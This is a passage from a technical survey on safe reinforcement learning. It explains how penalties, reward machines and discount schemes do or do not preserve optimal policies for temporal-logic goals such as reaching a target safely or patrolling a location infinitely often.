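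Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to an abrupt switch. For a fixed policy with average cost c, the exact best multiplier λ is 0 if c is below the limit d and the highest allowed value if c is above it. They replace this switch with a gradual rule that uses both c and a second average cost, m, which gives more weight to runs with high returns. Under this rule, λ becomes positive once c + m exceeds d. If high-return runs have about the same average cost as the others, m is close to c, so the penalty begins when c passes about half the limit.

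HASARD is a benchmark of tasks that the agent sees through a first-person camera. In 6 of 18 combinations of task and difficulty, the method earned a higher average reward than the human baseline while staying within the cost limit (5 or 50, depending on the task). In 4 of those 6, its average cost was also lower than the human baseline's. These are good results for keeping costs down, but an agent that stays within the limits may still violate G p in most of its runs.

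*Saute RL* (2022) aims for a stricter constraint, one that holds in practically every run and not just on average. It gives the policy the remaining safety budget as an extra input, much as a reward machine adds memory to the state. During training on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the methods compared as follows.

| Method | Average task reward | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
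|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Learned multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| Multiplier with the rule of Stooke and colleagues | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83.00 |
| *Saute RL* | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The stricter constraint cost about 5% of the task reward and removed nearly all of the violations.

The meaning of a limit on average cost also depends on whether every violating step counts or only the first. If every violating step has a cost of 1, an average cost of 0.1 can mean one violating step in one run out of 10, or ten violating steps in one run out of 100. The probability of satisfying G p is 0.9 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. If only the first violation has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, the average cost equals the probability of a violation, so a limit of 0.1 means at least a 90% chance of safety.

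*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) states the constraint directly as a probability. In one version of the problem, the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a goal while keeping the probability of avoiding bad states forever at or above a set minimum. Both probabilities stay between 0 and 1, however long the run lasts.

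Their simplest example shows that such a problem can need an unusual policy. The agent can wait or leave, and leaving leads to the goal or to a bad state with equal probability. The agent must avoid the bad state with probability at least 0.9. The best policy leaves with an overall probability of 0.2, which gives a 10% chance of reaching the goal and a 10% chance of reaching the bad state. An agent that leaves with some fixed probability at every step will eventually leave, so it has to choose at random once, at the start, whether to leave or wait forever.

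No penalty leads to this policy. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and the bad state carries a penalty of D, the agent always leaves when D is below 1 and never leaves when D is above 1. When D is exactly 1, all policies have the same return. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties suit constraints that allow no risk but not those that allow some.

### Capping or ending the task reward

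The remaining remedies change the task reward instead of the penalty. If the robot is rewarded only for its first ten deliveries, breaking the decoration lets it finish sooner but does not raise its total, so any positive penalty is enough. With discounting, finishing sooner has some value, but never more than 10 measured from the moment of breakage, so a penalty of 10 is enough for every γ. If the breakage happens by chance, the penalty must be larger, as before. It must be 1,000 to outweigh up to 10 extra deliveries for a one-percentage-point increase in risk.

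A cap changes the job, which is unacceptable if the office wants coffee every day. Instead, the machine can enter a terminal state at the first violation, after which the robot earns nothing. Breaking the decoration then forfeits all future deliveries instead of doubling them, so the robot avoids breaking it for every γ, even without a violation penalty.

This works because the deliveries have positive rewards. When each step has a negative reward, as in the quick gamble, the agent benefits from ending the run, so the designer needs a penalty again. In an example by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, each step has a reward of −1, and the agent is one step from an unsafe state that ends the run and two steps from the goal. The agent will go to the goal if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

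*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) handles both signs by making unsafe states permanent and charging C at every step spent there. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, that actions have no random effects, and that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. Comparing the best possible unsafe run with the worst possible safe one shows that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

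is enough. With step rewards between −1 and 0 and H = 10, the charge must exceed 2.87 for γ = 0.9, 1.11 for γ = 0.99 and 1.01 for γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1 it approaches 1, the cost of the worst safe step. A one-time penalty would have to grow without limit in the same task, because the step costs that the agent avoids by failing add up to 1/(1 − γ).

Ending the reward after a breakage doesn't remove the trade-off between speed and safety when breakages are random. Suppose the robot can make a delivery every 10 steps with a 0.5% chance of breaking something at each step, or every 20 steps without risk. With γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are about 6.7 and 5, so the robot takes the fast route and eventually breaks something with probability 1. It would take the safe route if γ were above about 0.995.

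If the task is a single delivery, a reward machine can avoid the trade-off. For F delivered ∧ G ¬broken, it can give a reward on delivery and take it back if something breaks later.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | delivery without a breakage | delivered | 1 |
| Waiting | breakage | failed (terminal) | 0 |
| Delivered | breakage | failed (terminal) | −1 |
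| Waiting or delivered | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

The total is 1 if the coffee arrives and nothing ever breaks, and 0 otherwise, so its expected value equals the probability of meeting the goal for any transition probabilities.

A larger penalty can make the robot score better by not trying to meet the goal. Suppose every policy that delivers the coffee also has a 2% chance of breaking something afterwards. Delivering then meets the goal with probability 0.98, while never delivering cannot meet it. If the penalty for the later breakage is 100 instead of 1, delivering has an expected total of 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1, and the robot does better by leaving the coffee where it is.

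## Paying for "infinitely often": why counting visits misleads, and how the count is capped

A reward machine can give a reward for a delivery and take it back after a breakage because each event happens at a definite step. No finite trace settles whether the patrol goal GF at-A is met, so there is no step at which a machine can give a final reward for success or a final penalty for failure. The Büchi automaton for this goal marks the transition taken when the agent is at A. Each passage through a marked transition or state is an accepting visit, and a trace meets the goal if it contains infinitely many accepting visits.

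### A reward for every visit

The obvious rule gives a reward of 1 for every accepting visit. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, applied a rule of this kind to all LTL goals. They compile the goal into a Rabin automaton. Each of its pairs (B, G) defines a reward that is positive in G, which the run must keep visiting, negative in B, which it must eventually avoid, and 0 elsewhere. A learning algorithm maximises the discounted sum of rewards for each pair separately, and a graph search then checks whether any of the resulting policies meets the goal with probability 1.

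Sadigh and colleagues reasoned that a discount factor close to 1 makes the agent keep returning to G and a large enough penalty keeps it out of B. They stated a theorem that turned out to be false: if some policy meets the goal with probability 1, their method finds such a policy for at least one pair when the discount factor and the penalty are large enough.

For the patrol goal, B is empty, so the rule counts visits to A. A trace meets the goal if and only if those visits never stop, but the count also depends on how frequent they are. The table compares five robots that all start at A, with γ = 0.99.

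| Robot's behaviour | Value under GF at-A | Total | Discounted sum | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A at every step | 1 | infinite | 100 | 1 |
| At A every second step | 1 | infinite | 50.3 | 0.5 |
| At A every tenth step | 1 | infinite | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Doubles the gap after every visit | 1 | infinite | 6.4 | 0 |
| At A for 1,000 steps, then never again | 0 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 0 |

With discounting, the robot that gives up after 1,000 steps earns about twice as much as the robot that returns every second step forever. Under the long-run average, the last two robots score the same, although only one meets the goal. The total separates success from failure for single runs, but every policy with some chance of success has an infinite expected total, so they all tie, as they do under the repeated reward for F p.

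### A certain patrol against a risky one

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example in which the count leads to the wrong choice. The agent chooses once between two actions. Action A always leads to an accepting state, and the agent then makes another visit every 2 steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state where the agent makes a visit at every step, and otherwise to a dead end with no visits at all. Counting visits gives

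V(A) = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) and V(B) = α/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, A is worth about 50 and B is worth 60. So the agent chooses B and fails 40% of the time, although A would have met the goal with certainty.

B has the higher value whenever α > 1/(1 + γ), a threshold that is 0.5025 for γ = 0.99 and approaches ½ as γ approaches 1. For F delivered, raising γ eventually makes the robot take the safe corridor, but here it makes the gamble slightly more attractive because it gives more weight to the visits that B adds in the distant future. With α = 0.6, the agent would choose A only if γ were below ⅔, which would make it ignore nearly everything more than ten steps away.

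The long-run average has the same fault, as Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 with an example called "riskReward". A robot in a grid of four cells must visit green cells infinitely often and never enter the blue cell. One action from the starting cell lets it do both with certainty. A second action leads to one green cell with probability p and to a different green cell with probability 1 − p. If p is above ½, the policy with the highest average reward takes the second action, even though it then meets the goal with probability less than 1. The automaton for this goal has one Rabin pair with an empty B, so the theorem of Sadigh and colleagues fails even with a single pair and no penalty to set.

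Having several pairs causes a separate problem, as the earlier grid with two safe resting cells shows. If "go" moves the robot sideways with probability p and otherwise up or down, the highest probability of ending up in the rewarded cell is 1/(2 − p) for one pair and 1/(1 + p) for the other. At p = 0.9, these are 0.91 and 0.53. Neither reaches 1 for any p strictly between 0 and 1, even though a robot that can rest in either cell always succeeds.

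*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives a version set in an office. A robot patrols rooms A, B, C and D at the corners of a floor, but an electrical wire hangs across the corridor between A and B. The robot can go from A to B through D and C and then retrace its steps, or it can try to fix the wire, which puts it out of action with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens a shorter circuit. Suppose the four corridors are equally long and the robot receives 1 per completed round. The safe route takes six corridor lengths and the circuit takes four, so the average reward per corridor length is 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for the safe route and 0.8/4 = 0.2 for trying the repair. The robot therefore tries to fix the wire, and would do so at any risk of damage below one in three.

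A penalty for failure doesn't solve the problem, because the automaton for GF at-A has no failed state, and a robot stuck in a stairwell produces the same empty labels as one on its way to A. A reward of -1 for every step away from A doesn't help either. It equals the visit reward minus 1 at every step, so the ranking of policies stays the same on runs that never end.

### Ending the run at random

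Hahn and colleagues fix the count by turning the endless patrol into a goal that a run can reach. They add a target state to the product and choose a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. At each accepting visit, the run moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as usual. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing else, so maximising its expected total reward also maximises its probability of reaching the target. The building doesn't have to change, because the learning program can draw a random number at each accepting visit to decide whether to end the run.

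The probability that a run gets past n visits without reaching the target is ζⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. If the visits continue forever, the run therefore reaches the target with probability 1, however long the gaps between visits. If the visits stop after n, it reaches the target with probability 1 − ζⁿ.

| Visits before they stop | ζ = 0.9 | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
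| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| They never stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A policy's score, the probability that it reaches the target, is at least its probability of meeting the goal. Only failed runs can make it higher, and Hahn and colleagues bound the excess. Any run eventually settles in a set of states that it never leaves. If f is the expected number of accepting visits before that happens, the excess is at most (1 − ζ)f, because 1 − ζⁿ ≤ n(1 − ζ).

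This bound gives a safe value of ζ. The proof needs to consider only policies that choose a fixed action in each state of the product. Among these, let δ be the gap between the highest probability of meeting the goal and the next highest, and let f_max be the largest value of f. If (1 − ζ) · f_max < δ, the excess of a policy that falls short is too small to make up for its lower probability of meeting the goal. There are finitely many fixed-action policies, so f_max is finite and δ is positive, which means there is always a threshold below 1 above which ζ is safe.

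When some policy can meet the goal with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works. A policy that is certain to reach the target has no chance of settling where visits have stopped, because a run could settle there before reaching the target and would then never reach it.

### The "deferred" experiment

Hahn and colleagues tested how ζ affects learning on a 41-state model called "deferred". The agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. Action a leads down a chain in which every transition is marked, but the visits stop when the chain ends. Action b leads down an unmarked chain to a place where the visits continue forever. Action a meets the goal with probability 0, and action b meets it with probability 1.

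They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged five repetitions. With ζ close to 0, nearly every run down the marked chain ended in the target before reaching the end of the chain, so the learned values of a and b were almost equal. The tool picks at random among actions that appear equally good, and its model checker calculated that the resulting policy had a 0.5 probability of meeting the goal. As ζ increased, the estimate for a fell until the tool no longer treated the two as equal, and the probability of success jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for a kept falling as ζ rose further, reaching its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

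In exact arithmetic, b is better than a at every ζ, but the difference can be too small for a learning algorithm to detect. b reaches the target with probability 1 and a does not. If the marked chain has about 20 transitions, a reaches the target with probability 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.18 at ζ = 0.99.

A high ζ also makes rewards rare, even for an agent that does everything right. At ζ = 0.9999, an agent that makes a visit at every one of 80 steps has less than a 1% chance of reaching the target in an episode, so nearly all of its episodes end without any reward.

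### Rewarding each visit without changing the ranking

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, address this delay. They keep the random exit but give a reward of 1 at every accepting visit, whether or not the run ends there. Each visit ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can end in the target only once, so

probability of reaching the target = (1 − ζ) × expected number of visits.

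The expected total is therefore the old score divided by 1 − ζ, so it ranks all policies in the same order. It lies between 0 and 1/(1 − ζ), which is 100 when ζ = 0.99. It is finite only because the run has a chance of ending at each visit. A single run can still collect more than any fixed amount, because the reward machine has a loop that gives a reward of 1 per round.

The random exit isn't essential. The run is still going after i visits with probability ζⁱ, so the expected total stays the same if the run never ends and the agent receives ζⁱ for a visit that follows i earlier ones. A run with n visits then earns

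1 + ζ + ζ² + … + ζⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ),

and a run with infinitely many visits earns exactly 1/(1 − ζ). In effect, the agent discounts the future only when it earns a reward. Steps between visits cost nothing. Under this rule every single run stays within the bounds, as well as the average over runs.

Q-learning can apply the right weight without the machine counting visits, by multiplying the next estimate by ζ after a marked transition and by 1 after any other. This method also scales down everything that follows a visit, including rewards for other tasks. If the designer instead used a counter to set each visit's reward to ζⁱ and left other rewards alone, the patrol would gradually become less important than the other tasks. With ζ = 0.99, all future patrol rewards after 1,000 visits add up to only 0.004, so a robot with another job would soon have a reason to stop patrolling.

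Voloshin and colleagues call the same idea eventual discounting. They give a reward of 1 in each accepting state and apply the discount factor only there. In their example, action A now leads to infinitely many visits with certainty, so it is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Action B does so with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to no visits, so it is worth 60. The agent chooses A, as it would for any α below 1. In the office with the hanging wire, the safe route is worth 100 and fixing the wire is worth 80.

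### Two discount factors

Before either of these papers on reward-triggered discounting, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a rule with two discount factors. Each accepting visit earns 1 − γ_B, and the agent discounts by γ_B after a visit and by γ after any other step. No run can earn more than 1. The designer must choose the factors so that, as γ approaches 1,

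(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

The discount for passing time must become negligible compared with the discount for a visit, for example by setting 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)². Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the expected return of any fixed policy then approaches its probability of meeting the goal.

The condition matters most when visits are rare. The table gives the return of a run that starts with a visit and repeats the visit at regular intervals. The run's value under the goal is 1 in every row.

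| Interval between visits | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9999 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 200 steps | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1 |

When the two factors are equal, the return is the ordinary count, scaled to a maximum of 1. The middle pair ranks A (0.99) above B (0.60), but if the safe patrol took 200 steps per visit, its return would be only 0.34 and the gamble would still rank higher. Setting γ_B = 0.999 and γ = 0.999999 raises that slower patrol's return to 0.83.

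Bozkurt and colleagues point out that Q-learning may settle on wrong values if the steps between visits aren't discounted, even though the last column looks better in every row. Suppose the estimate for every action in the stairwell starts at 1. Each update moves an estimate towards the reward of 0 plus the best next estimate, which is also 1, so the estimates never fall to their true value of 0.

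Starting all the estimates at 0 avoids this case but not others. Suppose a robot can wait on its square or make a move that leads to a good patrol half the time. A few early successes may raise the estimate for the move to 0.9, and the estimate for waiting rises with it, since a robot that waits can still make the move later. Further failures bring the move's estimate back to 0.5, but the estimate for waiting stays high because waiting leads back to the same square, where the highest estimate is now the one for waiting itself. Even a small discount on each time step makes such an estimate shrink.

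An agent with correct estimates can still fail to make accepting visits. Hahn and colleagues describe a product with one state and two actions, only one of which makes an accepting visit. Both actions have a value of 1, because the agent can always choose the accepting one next time. An agent that always breaks the tie in favor of the other action never makes a visit. Their tool therefore chooses at random among all the best actions, which makes visits recur with probability 1 in this example. With a discount on each step, the action without a visit has a slightly lower value, so the tie disappears.

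### How close to 1 is close enough?

Voloshin and colleagues bound what an agent can lose by using a particular discount factor. Let O be the expected number of accepting visits on the failed runs of a policy, and let O_max be the highest such number for any policy. The policy that maximises the eventually discounted return then falls short of the highest possible probability of success by at most

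2 · ln(1/γ) · O_max.

The argument resembles the one for ζ. When multiplied by 1 − γ, the return equals the probability of success plus a contribution from failed runs. A failed run with n visits contributes 1 − γⁿ, which is at most n · ln(1/γ). If failed runs average at most 10 visits, the loss is at most 0.20 for γ = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ = 0.999.

Failed runs can contain far more visits than that. Suppose that one patrol route carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of falling into the stairwell after each visit to A. The robot makes 10,000 visits on average before it falls, but it falls eventually with probability 1, so the route's value under GF at-A is 0. Another route carries a single 5% risk before the first visit and none afterwards, so its value is 0.95. With a discount of ζ at each visit, the doomed route scores

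(1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.9999ζ),

which is 0.99 for ζ = 0.99. The robot chooses the route that is certain to fail. It switches to the better one only when ζ is above about 0.998. If the risk per visit were 1 in a million, ζ would have to exceed 0.99998. The general bound is more cautious than necessary here, since it guarantees the right choice in the first case only for a factor above about 0.99995.

Every repair therefore has a safe setting for each finite environment, but the setting depends on probabilities that a learning agent doesn't know. For finite sets of states and actions, O_max is finite, and the loss shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. If there are infinitely many policies to choose from, as with continuous movements, O_max may be infinite, which makes the bound useless. Voloshin and colleagues describe policies that complete the patrol loop arbitrarily many times before failing, and suspect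 that no method can rule them out without strong assumptions about the environment.

The Oxford thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* tries to give designers usable numbers. It lets the reward for a visit depend on the number of earlier visits, up to a maximum count K. The first visits can then have very small rewards, so that an easy stretch of early visits doesn't distract the agent from a path that leads further. After a reward of r the agent discounts by 1 − r, and after any other step by γ. A theorem guarantees that every policy with the highest return is optimal for the goal if no reward exceeds some limit U and γ is high enough.

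The proof sketch suggests U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · N + D). C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run settles in a failing part of the product, D is the expected number of unmarked states before it settles in a successful part, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after it settles there. In the thesis's example, a gate sends the agent at random towards success or failure. C and D are at most 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

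These formulas are better as starting points than as guarantees, because they leave out δ, the gap between the best policy and the next one. If every visit earns 0.1, a run that makes ten visits and then fails still scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. A policy that always fails this way would score higher than one that meets the goal with probability 0.6.

The thesis also proposes replacing C and D with the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, for designers who know only those two figures. That value can be far too low. In a row of ten squares where each step slips back to the start half the time, a run takes 2,046 steps on average to get through. If every square is marked, it also makes 2,046 visits on average, but the proposed bound is 22.

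### Average rewards without restarts

All of these methods assume that training consists of many episodes, each starting afresh, but a robot that learns on the job has only one long run. For this setting, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, go back to simply counting visits and identify conditions under which this works with the long-run average reward.

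One condition is that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no stairwell can trap it. The other is that a successful trace stays successful when any finite stretch is added to its beginning, which is true for F p, GF p and FG p but not for G p. When both conditions hold, the agent can recover from every mistake, so the highest possible probability of meeting the goal is either 0 or 1. Maximizing the count then no longer favors more frequent visits over a higher chance of success, as it did in the choice between A and B.

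The automaton can still create dead ends that the building doesn't have. For the goal "eventually stay at A forever, or eventually stay away from A forever", the automaton must commit permanently to one of the two options. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state but incurs a penalty. The penalty must be large enough to keep the agent from resetting forever. If a policy resets on a fraction f of its steps and receives a reward of at most 1 on each other step, a penalty above 1/f makes its average reward negative. The designer must therefore base the penalty on the smallest f of any policy that keeps resetting, which again depends on the unknown environment. In their experiments, a penalty of 1 was enough for most tasks, but one task needed 150.

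Their guarantee covers policies that choose a fixed action in each state of the product, but it can fail for policies with unlimited memory. For the goal FG p, suppose an agent stays where p holds for one step, leaves and resets, then stays for two steps before resetting again, then three, and so on. It fails the goal because it keeps leaving, but the resets become so rare that its average reward equals that of staying forever. The translation therefore does not strictly preserve optimality, and Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine can do so for GF p under the long-run average.

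Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the ζ method and Bozkurt and colleagues' two-discount method, using a single run without restarts. They drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and task and trained each for 10 million steps. On many tasks, no combination for the older methods produced a policy that met the goal, while the new method had some that did on every task. This is a fair test of learning without restarts, but not of the older methods as they were meant to be used. With restarts and hand-tuned settings, all three methods found optimal policies. The new method took 1 second on a small frozen-lake task, where the ζ method took 20 and the two-discount method took 10, but it took 16 seconds on a large grid where the others took about 3.

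### When visits should also be frequent

A robot that passes A once a year meets the patrol goal, but few building managers would accept such rare visits. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) rejects eventual discounting for this reason. It trains agents to follow LTL instructions that they haven't seen in training, and discounts every step so that faster policies earn more. The paper accepts that such a policy may not have the highest probability of success, but expects the loss to be small in practice. The choice between A and B shows that the loss can be large, since the same rule reduces a certain success to a 60% chance.

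The alternative is to rank the two aims instead of adding them. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, the designer marks some states of a reward machine as accepting. The agent first maximises the probability of visiting these states infinitely often, then chooses the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that achieve that maximum. When the end of each round was marked as accepting, the office robot learned to patrol without going near the wire. The designer can still give a reward for each round, but that reward can no longer outweigh the risk from the wire.

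When the temporal goal ranks first and average reward second, the best policy can be one that never settles into a fixed cycle. Kazemi and colleagues consider an agent that must visit one state infinitely often but earns 1 per step in another. A policy that spends k steps earning between visits averages k/(k + 2) per step, so a larger k is always better. Only a policy that keeps increasing k forever meets the goal and reaches the maximum average of 1.

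One method interrupts the agent at random with a small probability β at each step. After an interruption, every step gives a lower reward than any ordinary step would until the agent makes an accepting visit. Because additional visits earn no extra reward, the agent makes them when interrupted and otherwise works on its other task. For a small enough β and a large enough penalty for avoiding the visit, the best fixed policy meets the goal with the highest possible probability and comes as close as the designer likes to the best average reward. In a two-state test, the learned policy met the goal with probability 1 and had an average reward of 0.999.

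## What discounted and average rewards can and cannot preserve

Every repair for GF p contains a number, such as ζ or the penalty for a reset, whose safe value depends on transition probabilities that the designer doesn't know. Proofs published since 2021 show that a discounted sum can't avoid such a number, even for F p and G p. They also show that one construction using a long-run average avoids it for every LTL goal, but the reward machine it produces is enormous.

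### When a certain success comes too late

Suppose the robot can reach the office in two ways. If it rushes, it arrives at the next step with probability p and otherwise falls into the stairwell. If it waits for the lift, the lift comes with probability q at each step and takes the robot to the office. As long as q is above 0, the lift comes eventually, so waiting delivers the coffee with probability 1.

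Alur and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that no reward machine with a discounted sum preserves the optimum for F p across all transition probabilities.

1. If p = 1 and q = 0, rushing always succeeds and waiting never does, so rushing must have the higher return. Call the difference ε.
2. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some step t add up to only a small fraction of ε.
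3. Now make q positive, but so small that the lift almost certainly hasn't come by step t. The return from waiting barely changes.
4. Lower p slightly below 1. The return from rushing barely changes either, so rushing still has the higher return. But waiting now succeeds with probability 1, and rushing doesn't.

The designer must choose the rewards and γ before knowing p and q. As with the corridor and the short cut, raising γ stops helping if the safe option is slow enough. With a single reward on arrival and γ = 0.99999, waiting for a lift that comes once in 10,000 steps has a return of 0.91, just above the 0.90 for rushing with p = 0.9. If the lift comes once in 100,000 steps, the return from waiting falls to 0.50.

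The proof puts no limit on the machine's memory, so it also rules out rewards that depend on the whole history in any other way. Alur and colleagues note that the proof adapts to G p. There, a discounted sum hardly distinguishes a policy that never fails from one that is certain to fail, but only after a very long time. The result also extends to GF p. If p stays true forever once it becomes true, "eventually" and "infinitely often" are the same goal, so a machine that worked for GF p would also have to work for the lift example.

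This failure requires randomness. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers deterministic systems in which an agent must reach a target safely. A policy that arrives at step N has a discounted value of βᴺ, where β is the discount factor, and a policy that never arrives has a value of 0. Because βᴺ is always positive, the best policy for every β succeeds whenever success is possible, and discounting only makes it take the fastest route.

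### What labels alone can achieve under an average

Long-run averages preserve the optimum for both goals, with a repeated reward for F p and a bonus on each safe step for G p. Alur and colleagues obtain the G p machine from the F p machine by replacing each reward r with 1 − r. Both machines depend only on labels, so a designer can write them without knowing how many squares the building has.

No machine of this kind works for GF at-A. The simplest candidate, a reward for every visit, favours frequent visits over guaranteed ones, and Alur and colleagues prove that every other label-only machine has the same weakness. Their proof compares the machine's "always" loops, where every step has the label "at A", with its "never" loops, where no step does. An agent that had to follow one of these loops forever would meet the goal only on an "always" loop, so a machine that worked would have to give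 every "always" loop a higher average reward than any "never" loop. The machine has finitely many loops that don't repeat a state, so some gap ε would separate the lowest "always" average from the highest "never" average.

An agent can meet the goal by going round a "never" loop m times, making a detour through A, and repeating this forever. As m grows, its average reward approaches that of the "never" loop. The alternative is a gamble that leads to an "always" loop with a probability slightly below 1 and otherwise to a dead end. For large enough m, the gamble has the higher average, so an agent that maximises the average takes an unnecessary risk.

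In the proof, the building is chosen after the machine, and the length of the patrol route depends on the machine's rewards. Alur and colleagues therefore left open whether a designer could succeed with a different machine for each set of states and actions.

### Rewarding commitment to one loop

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le and colleagues construct a machine that preserves the optimum under the long-run average reward for every ω-regular goal. These goals include all those that finite automata on infinite traces can express, and therefore every LTL goal. The machine reads the environment's states and the agent's actions as well as the labels.

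Suppose a robot in a hall can either stay there or step onto square A, from which its only move leads back to the hall. The goal is GF at-A. The hall and A form an accepting end component, a part of the product where the agent can remain forever and meet the goal. If every step in such a component earns a reward of 1, a robot that stays in the hall forever receives the highest possible average without ever visiting A.

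Le and colleagues therefore prescribe exactly one action for each state in the component. Here, the robot must step from the hall to A and then return. An agent that keeps taking the prescribed actions visits every state in this smaller component infinitely often with probability 1, so it meets the goal. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step in the component until the agent first deviates, and 0 from then on.

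Under this rule, every run averages either 0 or 1. Two comparisons show that the optimum survives:

- A run that averages 1 has committed to a loop that meets the goal, so a policy's expected average is never higher than its probability of success.
- Any policy can switch to the prescribed actions as soon as it reaches a state that has one. Successful runs reach such a state with probability 1, so the new policy's expected average is at least the old policy's probability of success.

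The highest average therefore equals the highest probability of success, and a policy that attains that average also attains that probability. The frequency of visits no longer matters. A certain patrol with a visit every two steps now averages 1, while a 60% chance of a patrol with a visit at every step averages 0.6. The rule discards some good policies, such as resting in the hall for a minute between visits, but an optimality-preserving translation is allowed to do that.

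So far, the designer has to know which moves are possible, though not how likely they are. Le and colleagues remove this requirement by having the machine store every move that has occurred and work out the components from that record. A recorded loop may have an exit that the agent hasn't found yet. An agent that repeats the prescribed actions forever will find any such exit with probability 1, and the machine then updates the loop. Discovering a new move also cancels the effect of an earlier deviation. Any rewards that the machine gave by mistake fall within a finite stretch of the run, so they don't affect the average.

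The drawback is that the machine can be very large, because it has to record which moves have occurred. With 100 squares and 4 actions, there are 40,000 conceivable moves and 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ conceivable records. If the designer already knows which moves are possible, the machine needs no record and is about as small as the automaton for the goal.

The construction doesn't contradict the negative result for GF p, because it produces a new machine for each set of states and actions. A machine that reads only labels can't specify "step to A from the hall", because the hall's label is empty and doesn't identify it. Reading states and actions isn't enough without memory, either. Besides the petrol-station example, Le and colleagues give one where the goal is to visit either of two states infinitely often, and no memoryless reward preserves the optimum across all transition probabilities.

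### The price of an average

Delivering the coffee a million steps later doesn't change the robot's long-run average reward, so an agent that chooses one action at a time may put off the delivery forever, like the robot standing still in the safe corridor. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) shows that this can happen even with two states and no randomness.

Averages are also harder to learn. In Q-learning, the discount factor shrinks the errors that pass from one estimate to the next, which makes the estimates converge. As Kazemi and colleagues explain, methods for average rewards have no such factor and rely on the structure of the environment instead. Differential Q-learning, the algorithm they use, keeps a running estimate r̄ of the best average reward per step. After each step it adjusts the estimate q(s, a) in proportion to

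r − r̄ + max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a),

and it adjusts r̄ in proportion to the same quantity. A single number r̄ serves all the states, which makes sense if the best average is the same everywhere, as it is in a communicating environment. The dead ends that an automaton can add would break this condition, hence the reset action.

Kazemi and colleagues note that most discounted algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. Le and colleagues nevertheless use a sequence of discounted problems to prove that an agent can learn a policy with the best average reward in any finite environment. In round k, their method solves the problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within 1/k of the best return, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These bounds add up to about 1.64, so only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every successful round produces a policy with the best average. Combined with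 their machine, this gives the first proof that an agent can learn an optimal policy for any LTL goal in the limit without knowing anything about the probabilities.

The designer can't tell from the proof when that round has come. Palasamudram and colleagues criticise the reliance on outside parameters with no connection to the environment. Their method for reaching a goal works in stages, shrinking the tolerance each time. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest, the result is exactly optimal. The delay therefore depends on that gap, which the agent still doesn't know in advance. Palasamudram and colleagues also show that any algorithm that learns to reach a goal can be turned into one for LTL.

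### How much training is enough?

For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a stronger guarantee, called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses a tolerance and an acceptable probability of failure. These, together with the sizes of the environment and the task description, determine a number N. The algorithm may propose policies that fall short of the best by more than the tolerance, but the probability that it does so more than N times is at most the chosen probability of failure.

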